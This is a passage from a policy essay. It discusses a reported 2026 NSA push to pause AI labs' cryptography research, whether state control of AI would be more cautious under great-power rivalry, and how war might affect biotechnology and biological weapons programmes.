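In the third episode, officials asked companies to stop. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was alarmed. One fear was that China would steal the work.

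*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

The NSA was also considering stricter rules that might require researchers to hold security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency the first look at any important result. Reuters could not find out whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for secret contracts, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

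On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not mention a pause. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

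OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, and said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thought the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research.

One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this one field. The proposed clearances could cause a longer delay, because companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or give the work to Americans. Some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their own research and then forbid them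 to read it.

### Whether state control would bring caution

The cryptography pause is good evidence that security officials can slow frontier AI. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump chose Clayton in October to lead a federal AI task force. Clayton's office oversees the NSA.

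A national project might be more careful than private companies. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* describes how, in 2023, competition between AI laboratories became a race between some of the largest companies on Earth. A single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, and could delay a model without losing customers. It could also better protect its work from theft. A government can also negotiate limits with another government, which a company cannot do on its behalf.

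But a national project would still have a foreign competitor. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, mathematically models when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. Neither condition would hold in a war between the United States and China, because they would be extremely hostile and both are very capable.

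The NSA's caution was also limited to concern about who would learn to break codes, and the proposed first look would give the agency an advantage. In wartime, officials might want the research to continue in secret, much as Britain hid its Colossus codebreaking machines. Research that pauses publicly may therefore speed up later in secret.

State control would probably reduce the danger of theft and careless publication, but it is less likely to make a government give up a weapon that seems useful, especially if officials think an enemy is about to get it. In 2026 the same administration tried to slow AI research that threatened American encryption and punished a company for limiting what the military could do with AI. Officials in a great-power war would have even more reason to restrict research that threatens their own side while rejecting limits on military use.

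### Biotechnology

A war over Taiwan would probably slow biotechnology less than AI, because biotechnology depends less on giant factories. Much of its equipment is widely available, and researchers with modest laboratories can repeat new techniques fairly quickly. AI has also sped up some of the underlying science. Ord notes that biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted some 200 million.

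War would change the motive for developing biological weapons, though perhaps not by much for a country that already has nuclear weapons. A contagious disease could spread back to the attacker's population, and a non-contagious one has few advantages over other weapons. Fear of an enemy's programme could be a stronger motive, as it was for Britain and the United States in the Second World War.

Legal limits on biological weapons are weak. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling them, but it has no inspection system and a member can withdraw with three months' notice. It allows research for protective purposes, and an experiment that makes a virus more infectious may look much the same whether its aim is defence or attack. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in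 history. It was not at war with another great power at the time, so rivalry and secrecy may be enough to drive such a programme.

Defensive work would speed up too. Ord writes that the fastest vaccine development before COVID-19 had taken ten years, while several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within one. The US government helped by paying for doses before companies knew whether the vaccines worked, and the US military's research agency had funded early work on the messenger RNA method behind two of them. That emergency was a pandemic, so governments can fund fast development without a war. A war could make some of this work harder, since vaccine trials and supplies often depend on cooperation between countries.

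Other protective technologies are useful against many diseases and hard to turn into weapons. One of Ord's examples is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could detect an unknown virus in waste water or airport air before doctors recognise an outbreak. Another is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. A frightened government might well pay for these, but public spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing even after COVID-19, and a military programme might favour protecting troops over fitting filters in schools.
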